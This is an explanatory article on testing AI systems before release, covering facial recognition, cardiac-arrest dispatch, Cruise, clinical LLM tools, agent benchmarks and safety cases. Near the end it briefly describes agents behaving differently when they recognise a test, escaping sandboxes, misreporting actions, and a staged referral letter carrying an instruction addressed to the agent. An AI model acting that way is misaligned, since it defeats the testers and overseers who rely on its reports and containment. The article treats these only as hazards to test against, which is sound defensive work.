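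Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the database tool in a form they knew was biased, because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the technology seemed to have gone into use without adequate safeguards. An acceptance criterion can prevent police from continuing to use a tool they know is biased only if managers agree beforehand to accept that they may lose leads.

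### From a false-match rate to people wrongly stopped

The software compares every face with every picture, so the number of false alerts grows with both the crowd and the watchlist:

expected false alerts ≈ people scanned × pictures on the list × *f*

Here *f* is the chance that a single comparison produces a false match. The NPL's rate of one in 6,000 for a list of 10,000 implies that *f* is about one in 60 million. The next step is to estimate how many of those alerts officers reject.

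Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed this step for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They analysed 42 alerts from six deployments. Officers rejected 16 alerts and tried to stop people in the other 26 cases, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they reached, 14 had been wrongly matched to someone on the list. If all 16 rejected alerts were also false, officers rejected about half of the false alerts (16 of 30). The table applies that share to the NPL's newer false-match rate.

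| People scanned | Pictures on the list | Expected false alerts | Expected wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 7,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 17 | 8 |

If 20 people on the list were among the 100,000 in the last row, the software would correctly flag about 18 of them, and about half of its alerts would be right. If only two were there, about one alert in ten would be right. Most alerts would then be false because so few people in the crowd are on the list, the same base-rate problem that affects sepsis alerts. Over 30 such days, officers would wrongly stop about 230 people. These are estimates for an invented crowd, and officers today may reject more or fewer false alerts than they did in 2019.

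The first two rows are close to a real deployment. Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), a news digest, reports that police in Norwich scanned more than 7,000 people in November 2026 without a match. About 31% of the time, software as accurate as NeoFace would produce no false alerts in a crowd of that size with a watchlist of 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 7,000 scans without a false alert show only that the false alert rate is below about one in 2,300, which is much weaker than the NPL's result. The deployment also can't show whether any wanted people walked past.

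Some people are more likely than others to be misidentified, which an average error rate doesn't show. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* describes how police in central London stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. The software may repeatedly flag someone who closely resembles a person on the list until police remove the picture or record the earlier mistake, so the lookalike's risk isn't a fresh one in 6,000 at each camera. A test on randomly chosen passers-by would include few such people, so testers should recruit siblings and other lookalikes.

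### A model that recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did

Emergency medical services can get much closer to a proper trial, because ambulance crews soon find out what was wrong with the patient. In Copenhagen, the medical dispatchers who answer ambulance calls have to recognise a cardiac arrest from the caller's description, so that they can send help and coach the caller through chest compressions. Researchers tested software that transcribes the call and shows an alert if it detects a possible cardiac arrest.

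Testing began with stored data. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019), by Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, tested the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, including 918 cardiac arrests. The software recognised 84.1% of the arrests, in a median of 44 seconds, while the dispatchers who had taken the calls recognised 72.5%, in a median of 54 seconds. From these results alone, a service might have expected to recognise about 100 more arrests in a similar year.

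The live trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software analysed 169,049 calls and flagged a possible cardiac arrest in 5,242 of them. Dispatchers saw the alert for a random half of the flagged calls, and the software hid it for the rest, so the study was both a silent trial and a controlled trial. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (2021).

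| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with an alert | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Arrests the dispatcher missed | 22 | 32 |

The model again had a higher sensitivity than dispatchers working without it (85.0% against 77.5%). But showing the alerts to dispatchers did not significantly improve their recognition of cardiac arrests. Based on the counts in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the alerts runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better.

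Part of the explanation is that the model and the dispatchers tended to recognise the same cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who could not see the alerts still recognised nine in ten of the arrests the model flagged, so the alerts could help with only the remaining tenth. Dispatchers who could see the alerts still missed 22 of the arrests the model flagged. They may have learned to discount the alerts, since only about one in eight was right, or the alerts may have come too late, but the trial did not establish which.

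A bigger trial might have found a small benefit, which could be worthwhile for such a deadly condition. For a service deciding where to focus, though, the result suggests improving how dispatchers respond to alerts, or developing a model that detects the arrests they miss. The comparison of sensitivities would have suggested only that the software was ready to use.

### A driverless car that moved after a crash

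A dispatcher can ignore a bad alert, but a driverless car acts without waiting for a person to check its output. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

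According to Cruise's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the second movement happened because the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software was designed to pull out of traffic after some kinds of crash so that the car would not block the road, and it did that here with the woman underneath. In hazard analysis terms, pulling over was a command given when harmful, because a response that makes sense after a scraped door can kill someone after a frontal collision with a pedestrian.

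Cruise's cars had covered roughly five million miles without a driver by then. The company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On those figures, five million miles had a 5% to 39% chance of including at least one such crash. By the 3/*p* rule, Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles to be fairly sure of encountering the problem on the road. Engineers could have looked for it on a closed track instead, by placing a dummy under a stopped car and checking that the car stayed still. They would first have had to consider what a car should do after a crash, as well as how to avoid one.

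Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, according to the department, the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its vehicles. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report had left out the dragging. An investigator who knew only about the first impact would have studied how the car detects pedestrians and might have left the dangerous manoeuvre in place.

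### When is a live trial a deployment?

Cruise's cars were gathering test data while carrying passengers. Police use of facial recognition raises the same problem, except that the people whose faces it scans, unlike Cruise's passengers, have not chosen to use the system.

Police forces argue that they can learn some things about live facial recognition only on the street. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath on 25 November 2026, using equipment from South Wales Police, and described it as a chance to learn from an experienced force. There is a good technical case for testing on the street, since weather, crowds and camera angles can change the error rate. Forces also cite results. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley says that the technology is taking thousands of dangerous and wanted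 offenders off London's streets. That is a serious benefit if officers would not otherwise have found them, but arrest counts can't show how many they would have found anyway.

Vendors can make a similar case for trials in real buildings, and US law provides for such trials. The Department of Homeland Security's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* offer liability protection, normally for up to 36 months, while a company collects evidence of effectiveness from a trial deployment. This encourages companies to gather evidence they might otherwise never have, but the public may encounter a product before anyone has shown that it works.

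Civil-liberties groups object that police can call a deployment a trial without changing what happens to the people scanned. Fussey and Murray made a related criticism of the Metropolitan Police's early facial recognition trials, in which officers combined research with ordinary police work. Participants in medical research can normally refuse, but in these trials officers stopped people the software flagged, and anyone who wanted to avoid being scanned might have had to take another route. Campaigners still describe the technology as intrusive and indiscriminate, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

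Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court, arguing that its policy placed no meaningful constraints on where and how officers could use the cameras (Computer Weekly, *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*). On 21 April 2026, the High Court ruled that the policy was lawful (High Court of Justice, *Press Summary*, 2026). Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the case was narrow. The judges had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights, so their ruling does not establish how accurate the system is or whether it reduces crime.

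Police use of facial recognition has continued to grow. The Metropolitan Police planned permanent cameras on London's Oxford Street for December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). On 4 November, the Home Office promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Police could answer much of the objection by testing the software without stopping anyone. They could set up cameras in a real street with a watchlist made up only of volunteers, and send the alerts to researchers instead of officers. The volunteers would walk past at known times, so the researchers could count how many the software missed. Every alert on anyone else would be false. Officers could practise separately with actors, as the doctors at Imperial College did with a mannequin, to show how often they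 accept a wrong match.

Such a test would still scan passers-by without their consent, so people who object to the scanning itself would still object even if the police deleted every image immediately. The test also couldn't show whether the technology helps police catch more wanted people. To find out, a force could use the cameras on randomly chosen days and compare arrests of people on the list, including those made by ordinary policing, on days with and without the cameras. That trial would also be a deployment, and the force would need to justify the stops before it began.

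## What changes when the model writes text or takes actions?

A sepsis model outputs a number, which a hospital can later compare with the patient's outcome. A language model writes advice, notes or letters. Two good answers to the same question may share almost no sentences, and one paragraph can combine a correct diagnosis with a wrong dose. Testers therefore have to agree on what an error is before they can count the errors in such text.

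### Marking without an answer key

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. The tool sends a clinician's notes about a patient to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns comments on them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of the tool's first version. Penda's quality team scored 99 responses on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding) and gave none a score below 3.

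Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the same version. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. At that rate, an audit of 99 responses would almost never find none:

(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

The difference is therefore too large to be due to chance, but how the panel marked the visits can explain some of it. The panel counted minor safety concerns as well as major ones. It found major concerns in only 2.5% of visits, and at that rate an audit of 99 visits would find none about 8% of the time. The panel also looked only at the tool's longest form of advice, which leaves more room for mistakes.

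Some mistakes are obvious only to people who know the clinics. The model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Researchers try to make marking more consistent with written guides. In Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, panels of doctors scored answers on 11 qualities, including accuracy, safety and suitability for the setting, without knowing who or what had written them. Guides do not remove disagreement, however. Korom and colleagues trained 108 doctors with examples of each score, then had two doctors mark the same visit in about a quarter of cases. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

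κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The doctors' agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error had a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Many teams use another language model as the marker because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply. In the Penda study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other. Yet its marks showed AI Consult reducing treatment errors by 21.5%, while the doctors' marks showed a 12.7% reduction. This may be because GPT-4.1 gives higher marks to the kind of treatment plan recommended by GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model. A team that uses a model as its marker should also have people mark a sample, then compare the measured benefit as well as the individual scores.

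### The same tool before and after coaching

The 12.7% comes from a study of AI Consult's second version, which checks the notes automatically as the clinician moves between parts of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

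In the first month, clinicians had some training but no continuing coaching. Those with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the model responded too slowly. The delay grew as more clinics called the model at once, so testing before launch had not revealed it. Engineers rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked at resolving red warnings. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

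| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction after the fixes and coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

A hospital that tested the tool for only the first month might have concluded that it hardly affected treatment. Penda changed the speed, the prompts and the coaching at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The first month's treatment result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% more errors to 11% fewer.

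The doctors rated written records and did not see the patients. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve those ratings without improving care to the same extent. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped write it.

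A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics and measured their health directly. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which does not establish a benefit but is compatible with a modest one. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians had no extra incentives to act on the advice, and they followed it fully in only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed.

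An average can also hide a rare but important success. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

Clinicians at Penda sometimes ignored the model's good advice and sometimes accepted its bad advice. In the review of the first version, they changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of visits. But they at least partly adopted its advice in 67 of the 115 cases where it was harmful. The reviewers found no patient who came to harm as a result.

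### When members of the public ask the questions

Penda's clinicians could recognise some bad advice because they had medical training. In a randomised study led from the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with people who lacked that training. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they liked.

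When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Much of the knowledge was lost in the conversation because participants left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered. Simulated conversations, in which language models played the patients, did not predict the failures seen with real people. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a developer would still need to test with people to show this.

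Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

### Right once or right every time

An ordinary benchmark would probably have included only one of those two messages, and only one reply to it. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so even the same message can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem.

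The researchers collected six answers to each task from 18 models. If *c* of the six are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model that gets five of six tries right scores 83% on a single try. If four of those six tries are drawn at random, at least one is certain to be right, but the chance that all four are right is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the chances of four right answers for each of the four versions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

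| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. On average across models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong all six times. Repeating the question would not reveal those errors to someone who did not already know the answer. Testers also need to vary the question, because when one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four versions, it usually failed on only one, and a tester who tried a single version could easily have missed the fault.

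These scores exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had already got wrong. People also made mistakes, scoring an average of 90.8% on the original version of each task. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, a problem that matters less for software that handles only text.

Consistency also depended on how much reasoning the model did before answering, which many models let the user choose. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models lost 18 to 20 percentage points on the stricter measure. A hospital that tested such a model at the high setting and then switched to the low one for faster replies would be using a system it had not tested.

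### A note-writer that added things nobody said

Inconsistency is harder to notice in a long document, where one wrong sentence may appear among many correct ones. TORTUS, a product used in British healthcare, transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The clinician must review the draft before it enters the patient's record. The company, TORTUS AI, self-registered the product as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, on the basis that it only helps with documentation.

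A product's behaviour can move beyond the purpose for which it was tested or approved, which the company TORTUS calls scope drift. In one test, its product wrote in a draft that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which nobody had said. A doctor who relied on that sentence might overlook a lung disease caused by asbestos.

TORTUS AI studied the problem in 2025–26 in a regulatory sandbox run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The results are in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The regulator helped shape the questions and advised on methods, but the company ran all the tests and analysed the results itself.

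It tested two safeguards. A filter called the Shell compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript does not support. The Context Guardrail checks any extra information that clinicians type in. It is meant to block instructions for the model to do more than write notes, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis and treatment plan.

To measure drift, the company's software split each note into chunks and looked for chunks that neither the transcript nor the clinician's typed information supported. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged whether each unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If the answer was yes for even one chunk, the note counted as having drifted.

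The virtual tests used simulated consultations in which testers always typed a problematic instruction or comment into the box. The "real-world" tests used real consultations, which the software processed again in the background with the safeguards on or off. Clinicians and patients never saw these extra drafts, so this was a kind of silent trial.

| Safeguards switched on | Virtual: chunks with drift | Virtual: notes with drift | Real: chunks with drift | Real: notes with drift |
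|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2% | 56% | 2.9% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 1.7% | 42% | 2.8% | 30% |
| Shell only | 0.4% | 13% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Both | 0.3% | 10% | 1.3% | 20% |

The Shell produced most of the improvement in both settings. Even so, one real note in five still contained drift with both safeguards on, although only 1.3% of chunks did. Small rates add up over a long note. If a note had 17 chunks and each had an independent 1.3% chance of drift, the chance of at least one would be:

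1 − (1 − 0.013)¹⁷ ≈ 20%

The Context Guardrail helped in the virtual tests but had no statistically significant effect on real consultations. Clinicians typed in the text box in only about 15% of those consultations, and they rarely tried to make the software do anything it shouldn't. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the regulator's expert committee warned that manufacturers who rely on such artificial tests may prepare for situations that rarely occur and miss the variety of ordinary use. The guardrail could still be useful, because it is meant for rare misuse, which testers have to stage.

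The drift figures have several weaknesses. They depend on GPT-5.2's judgment of what could affect care, and another marker might have judged differently. The Shell and the drift measure both look for text that the transcript does not support, so if they make similar mistakes, the measure will miss some of the errors that the Shell lets through. Neither the drift measure nor the company's main accuracy score counts omissions, so a note that left out a patient's penicillin allergy could get a perfect score. The company also did not measure how many errors clinicians would have corrected, or how many they make when they write notes themselves. Clinicians advising the MHRA accepted that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription.

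Whether all of this should count as scope drift is debatable. UK law classifies a device by its manufacturer's intended purpose, and the company accepts that a mistake does not by itself change that purpose. An invented sentence about asbestos might therefore be only an error in a documentation tool. The argument for a stricter view is that readers can't tell a false statement in a note from a deliberate suggestion, and either can influence a diagnosis. The company concludes that classifying such products by intended purpose alone may not be enough.

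A product's scope can also grow one feature at a time. Numan, another company in the programme, has a chatbot called Nu that coaches people on its weight-loss programme. At an MHRA workshop, participants discussed versions that would explain blood test results, remember earlier conversations and tailor advice to a patient's condition. They felt that each feature seemed low-risk but that the combination looked like a medical device. A company that tests only the newest feature would miss this.

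### When the vendor changes the model

TORTUS AI and Penda built their tools around general-purpose models from other companies. The vendor may update or withdraw such a model, so the tool's behaviour can change even if neither the hospital nor the tool's maker has changed any code. Companies in the UK programme told the MHRA that these changes are hard to trace to a single event. Using a fixed model version helps while the vendor still offers it. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could switch models, which is useful when a better one appears, but each new combination of model and prompts needs testing.

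A practical precaution is to store a set of test cases and rerun them after every change. For a note-writer, the set might contain 300 transcripts, each paired with a few facts that must appear in the note, such as allergies and doses, and a few plausible false statements that must not. As with the 300 simulated alerts, a run without an error would suggest an error rate below 1%. A service that writes 10,000 notes a day could still produce up to 100 faulty ones daily at that rate. Participants at the workshop behind MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* made the same point about scale, and recommended monitoring the model, its prompts and the clinical outcomes together after release.

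Developers should run each stored case several times, since the model may produce one good note by luck. They should also add new cases from time to time, so that they do not fit their prompts to the old ones.

### When an error becomes an act

A clinician can delete a wrong sentence from a draft note, but an agent with access to the ordering system can turn the same mistake into a blood test, a prescription or a cancelled appointment before anyone reads it. The chance of an error also grows with each step an agent takes. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

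Testers therefore need somewhere for an agent to act without consequences. MedAgentBench, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2025, is a simulated electronic record system with the records of 100 patients and 300 tasks written by doctors. The agent must look something up in some tasks and change the record in others, for example by ordering a test. It sends its requests in the standard format that real record systems use and gets one attempt at each task.

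The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of the tasks. It completed 85% of those that only required information but 54% of those that required an action. These figures probably underestimate today's agents, because developers have since released far more capable models. The gap between the two kinds of task is still a reason to report them separately, because an average could hide a weakness in the tasks that can do harm.

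A simulated record system lets testers check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. An agent may report that it ordered a test when it ordered none, ordered two, or ordered one for the wrong patient. If the invented hospital wanted an agent to order routine follow-up tests, its testers could stage faults like these and inspect the records afterwards.

| Staged fault | What the records must show |
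|---|---|
| Two patients on the ward have the same name | No order for the wrong patient |
| The ordering system accepts a request but its confirmation never arrives | One order, not two |
| The patient's weight is missing, and the test depends on it | No order, and a question to the nurse |
| A referral letter contains an instruction addressed to the agent | No action based on that instruction |
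| A doctor cancels the request while the agent is working | No order after the cancellation |

Simulated tasks with a fixed record and one correct result leave out patients whose condition changes and colleagues who give conflicting instructions.

A silent trial also works less well for agents than for a risk score. The hospital can log what the agent tries to do with live cases and block every action, but the agent's next step then depends on a result that does not exist. If the agent tries to order a potassium test, there will be no potassium level to read unless a doctor ordered the test anyway. The hospital can use the trial to evaluate the agent's first action in each case, but it needs a simulation or a supervised pilot to test later steps. In the pilot, the hospital could let the agent prepare orders, require a nurse or doctor to approve each one, and limit the agent's access to what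 the task requires.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a record system full of patients called "Test Patient" could mislead testers about how an agent would behave on a ward. Testers can make the simulated records more realistic and compare the agent's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour during the supervised pilot.

Agents have also got out of test environments and reached other computer systems, so those environments failed as sandboxes. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into such incidents.

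A hospital can test an agent most safely in a separate copy of its record system that contains invented patients and has no network connection to the live one. The copy's passwords should work nowhere else, its messages should go to dummy phones, and the agent should be unable to alter the log of its own actions. Before the hospital lets the agent in, its security staff should try to reach the live system from inside the copy.

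## When is a system ready for release, and who decides?

After a sandbox test, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough to justify using the system on real people. Often more than one organisation has a say. A company that makes a medical product usually needs permission to sell it from a regulator or an approved assessor, and each hospital then decides whether to use it. A police force, however, can often decide on its own whether to use a system.

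### Setting the pass mark before the test

Teams should fix their acceptance criteria before they see any results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever measure the system happened to do well on. Suppose an update brings no benefit but has a 5% chance of passing any single test by luck. If the team can choose between five independent tests afterwards, the chance that the update passes at least one is:

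1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A criterion also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. The invented hospital from the hazard analysis wants to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points in a silent trial with 246 sepsis patients. It might pass the system only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 75%, which requires a measured sensitivity of about 80% or higher, so passing would depend partly on chance.

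| True sensitivity | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4% |
| 80% | About 50% |
| 85% | 99% |

This rule would stop nearly every system with a sensitivity of 75%, but also half of those with a true sensitivity of 80%. With four times as many sepsis patients, a system that truly reaches 80% would pass about 97% of the time, but the trial would need nearly 25,000 patients in total. The hospital therefore has to decide whether delaying a good system is worse than launching a poor one. That judgment can't be made from statistics, so the hospital's doctors, nurses and patients should help make it.

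### Which differences matter to patients?

A statistical test can detect a change too small to matter when there are enough cases, and can miss one that matters a great deal when there are few. In these invented examples, a supplier compares two versions of a sepsis model.

| Test cases | Sepsis cases per version | Old sensitivity | New sensitivity | Statistically significant? | Extra missed cases per 1,000 |
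|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients across a whole country | 100,000 | 80.0% | 79.5% | Yes | 5 |
| Kidney patients at one hospital | 50 | 80% | 70% | No | 100 |

The MHRA met this problem repeatedly in its regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock. One product, Octopath, looks for cancer in images of tissue. Its sensitivity was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week, apparently because the mix of patients changed. Chance would also cause some variation. If a laboratory saw 50 cancers a week, the measured sensitivity would fall below 85% in about four weeks of the year even if nothing about the software or the patients changed. A laboratory that used 85% as its alarm level would have to investigate each time, and its staff might soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

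Software for rare diseases is harder to evaluate. Eye2Gene helps detect rare genetic eye diseases, so it has few patients to learn from, and genetic tests often can't confirm which disease a patient has. Its makers might see a statistically significant change without knowing whether the software had become better or worse.

The MHRA recommends that manufacturers justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds. A hospital could first decide how many additional missed patients would make it switch the system off, then calculate how many cases it needs to detect an increase of that size. If it will never have that many cases, it needs another safeguard, such as having a doctor review every missed case.

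### Better than the people who do the job now?

If a hospital insisted on error-free software, its clinicians would go on making the errors they make now. For transcription software, the MHRA's expert advisers favoured a measure that combines the frequency and severity of errors. Suppose clinicians make 12 errors per 1,000 notes, one of which is a wrong dose, and software makes eight, four of which are wrong doses. The software would make a third fewer errors but would probably be more dangerous.

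Human judgement is also a poor reference standard if the software detects more than people do. Octopath found 32% more mitoses (dividing cells, which help show how aggressive a tumour is) than pathologists did, and molecular staining, a separate laboratory technique, supported a high proportion of its findings. If testers treated the pathologists' count as the truth, they would mark those extra cells as mistakes. More generally, if 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that copied every human mistake would score 100%.

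The makers of another product, PANProfiler Colorectal, suggested measuring agreement instead of accuracy when no reliable reference exists. They also proposed reporting how often their software gives a definite answer that could replace a laboratory test. Without this figure, a product could look good because it declined the difficult cases. Software that was 95% accurate but answered in only 60% of cases would leave the laboratory to test the other 40%.

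### A safety case for one alert system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method comes from other industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British public inquiry recommended that operators write a safety case for every offshore installation. In England, two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, have long required safety cases from makers of health software and from the organisations that install it.

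In a safety case, the writers have to connect each test result to a claim and state their assumptions. Without this, readers may have to guess what the results prove. The invented hospital could summarise its safety case on one page, again with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On four adult wards, with at least two nurses on duty in each, the alert system will not reduce the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics within an hour. That share was 80% before the launch. |
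| Evidence | The software passed every replay test, including 60 cuts to the laboratory feed and 300 alerts around shift changes. The model caught 80% of sepsis cases in the silent trial. In the pilot, nurses examined 90% of flagged patients within 30 minutes. |
| Weakest assumption | Nurses will still notice sepsis in patients for whom no alert arrives. |
| Monitoring | A doctor reviews every sepsis case each month and records who noticed it first. The project team checks response times and missing data every week. |
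| Rollback trigger | Fewer than 45 of the last 60 sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, or one alert named the wrong patient. |
| Authority to stop | The senior nurse on duty can switch the alerts off without asking anyone, and the ward returns to its old routine. |

The weakest assumption could decide whether the claim is true. If the model catches 80% of cases and nurses promptly examine 90% of those patients, the alerts lead to timely care for 72% of sepsis patients at most. The other 28% depend on staff noticing for themselves. If staff notice half of them in time, the total is higher than before the launch:

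0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 86%

If staff have come to rely on the alerts and notice only a fifth, the total is lower than before:

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.2 ≈ 78%

The hospital could not find out which of these will happen by testing the software. The MHRA advises manufacturers to monitor over time how well staff check a product's output. One suggestion from its workshops was to track how long staff spend on each review and how much of the output they edit, which could show that checking is getting worse before anyone is hurt.

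The rollback trigger should be set as carefully as an acceptance criterion. If 86% of patients were really getting antibiotics in time, the chance that fewer than 45 out of 60 would get them in time is below 1%, so false alarms would be rare. If the true share had fallen to 70%, the trigger would fire about three-quarters of the time. But the hospital might need months to see 60 sepsis patients, so it also has a trigger that a single event can set off.

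A safety case can miss a fatal danger. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the engineers had missed the danger, partly because many people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. A hospital should therefore give its safety case to someone who gains nothing from the launch and has the authority to block it.

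### Agreeing on updates in advance

A safety case describes one version of a system, but developers keep changing their software. If they need new approval for every update, they may put off useful ones. The company and its assessor can instead agree in advance which updates the company may release, and after which tests. Regulators call this a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, a plan describes the permitted changes, how the company will make them safely and what their impact could be.

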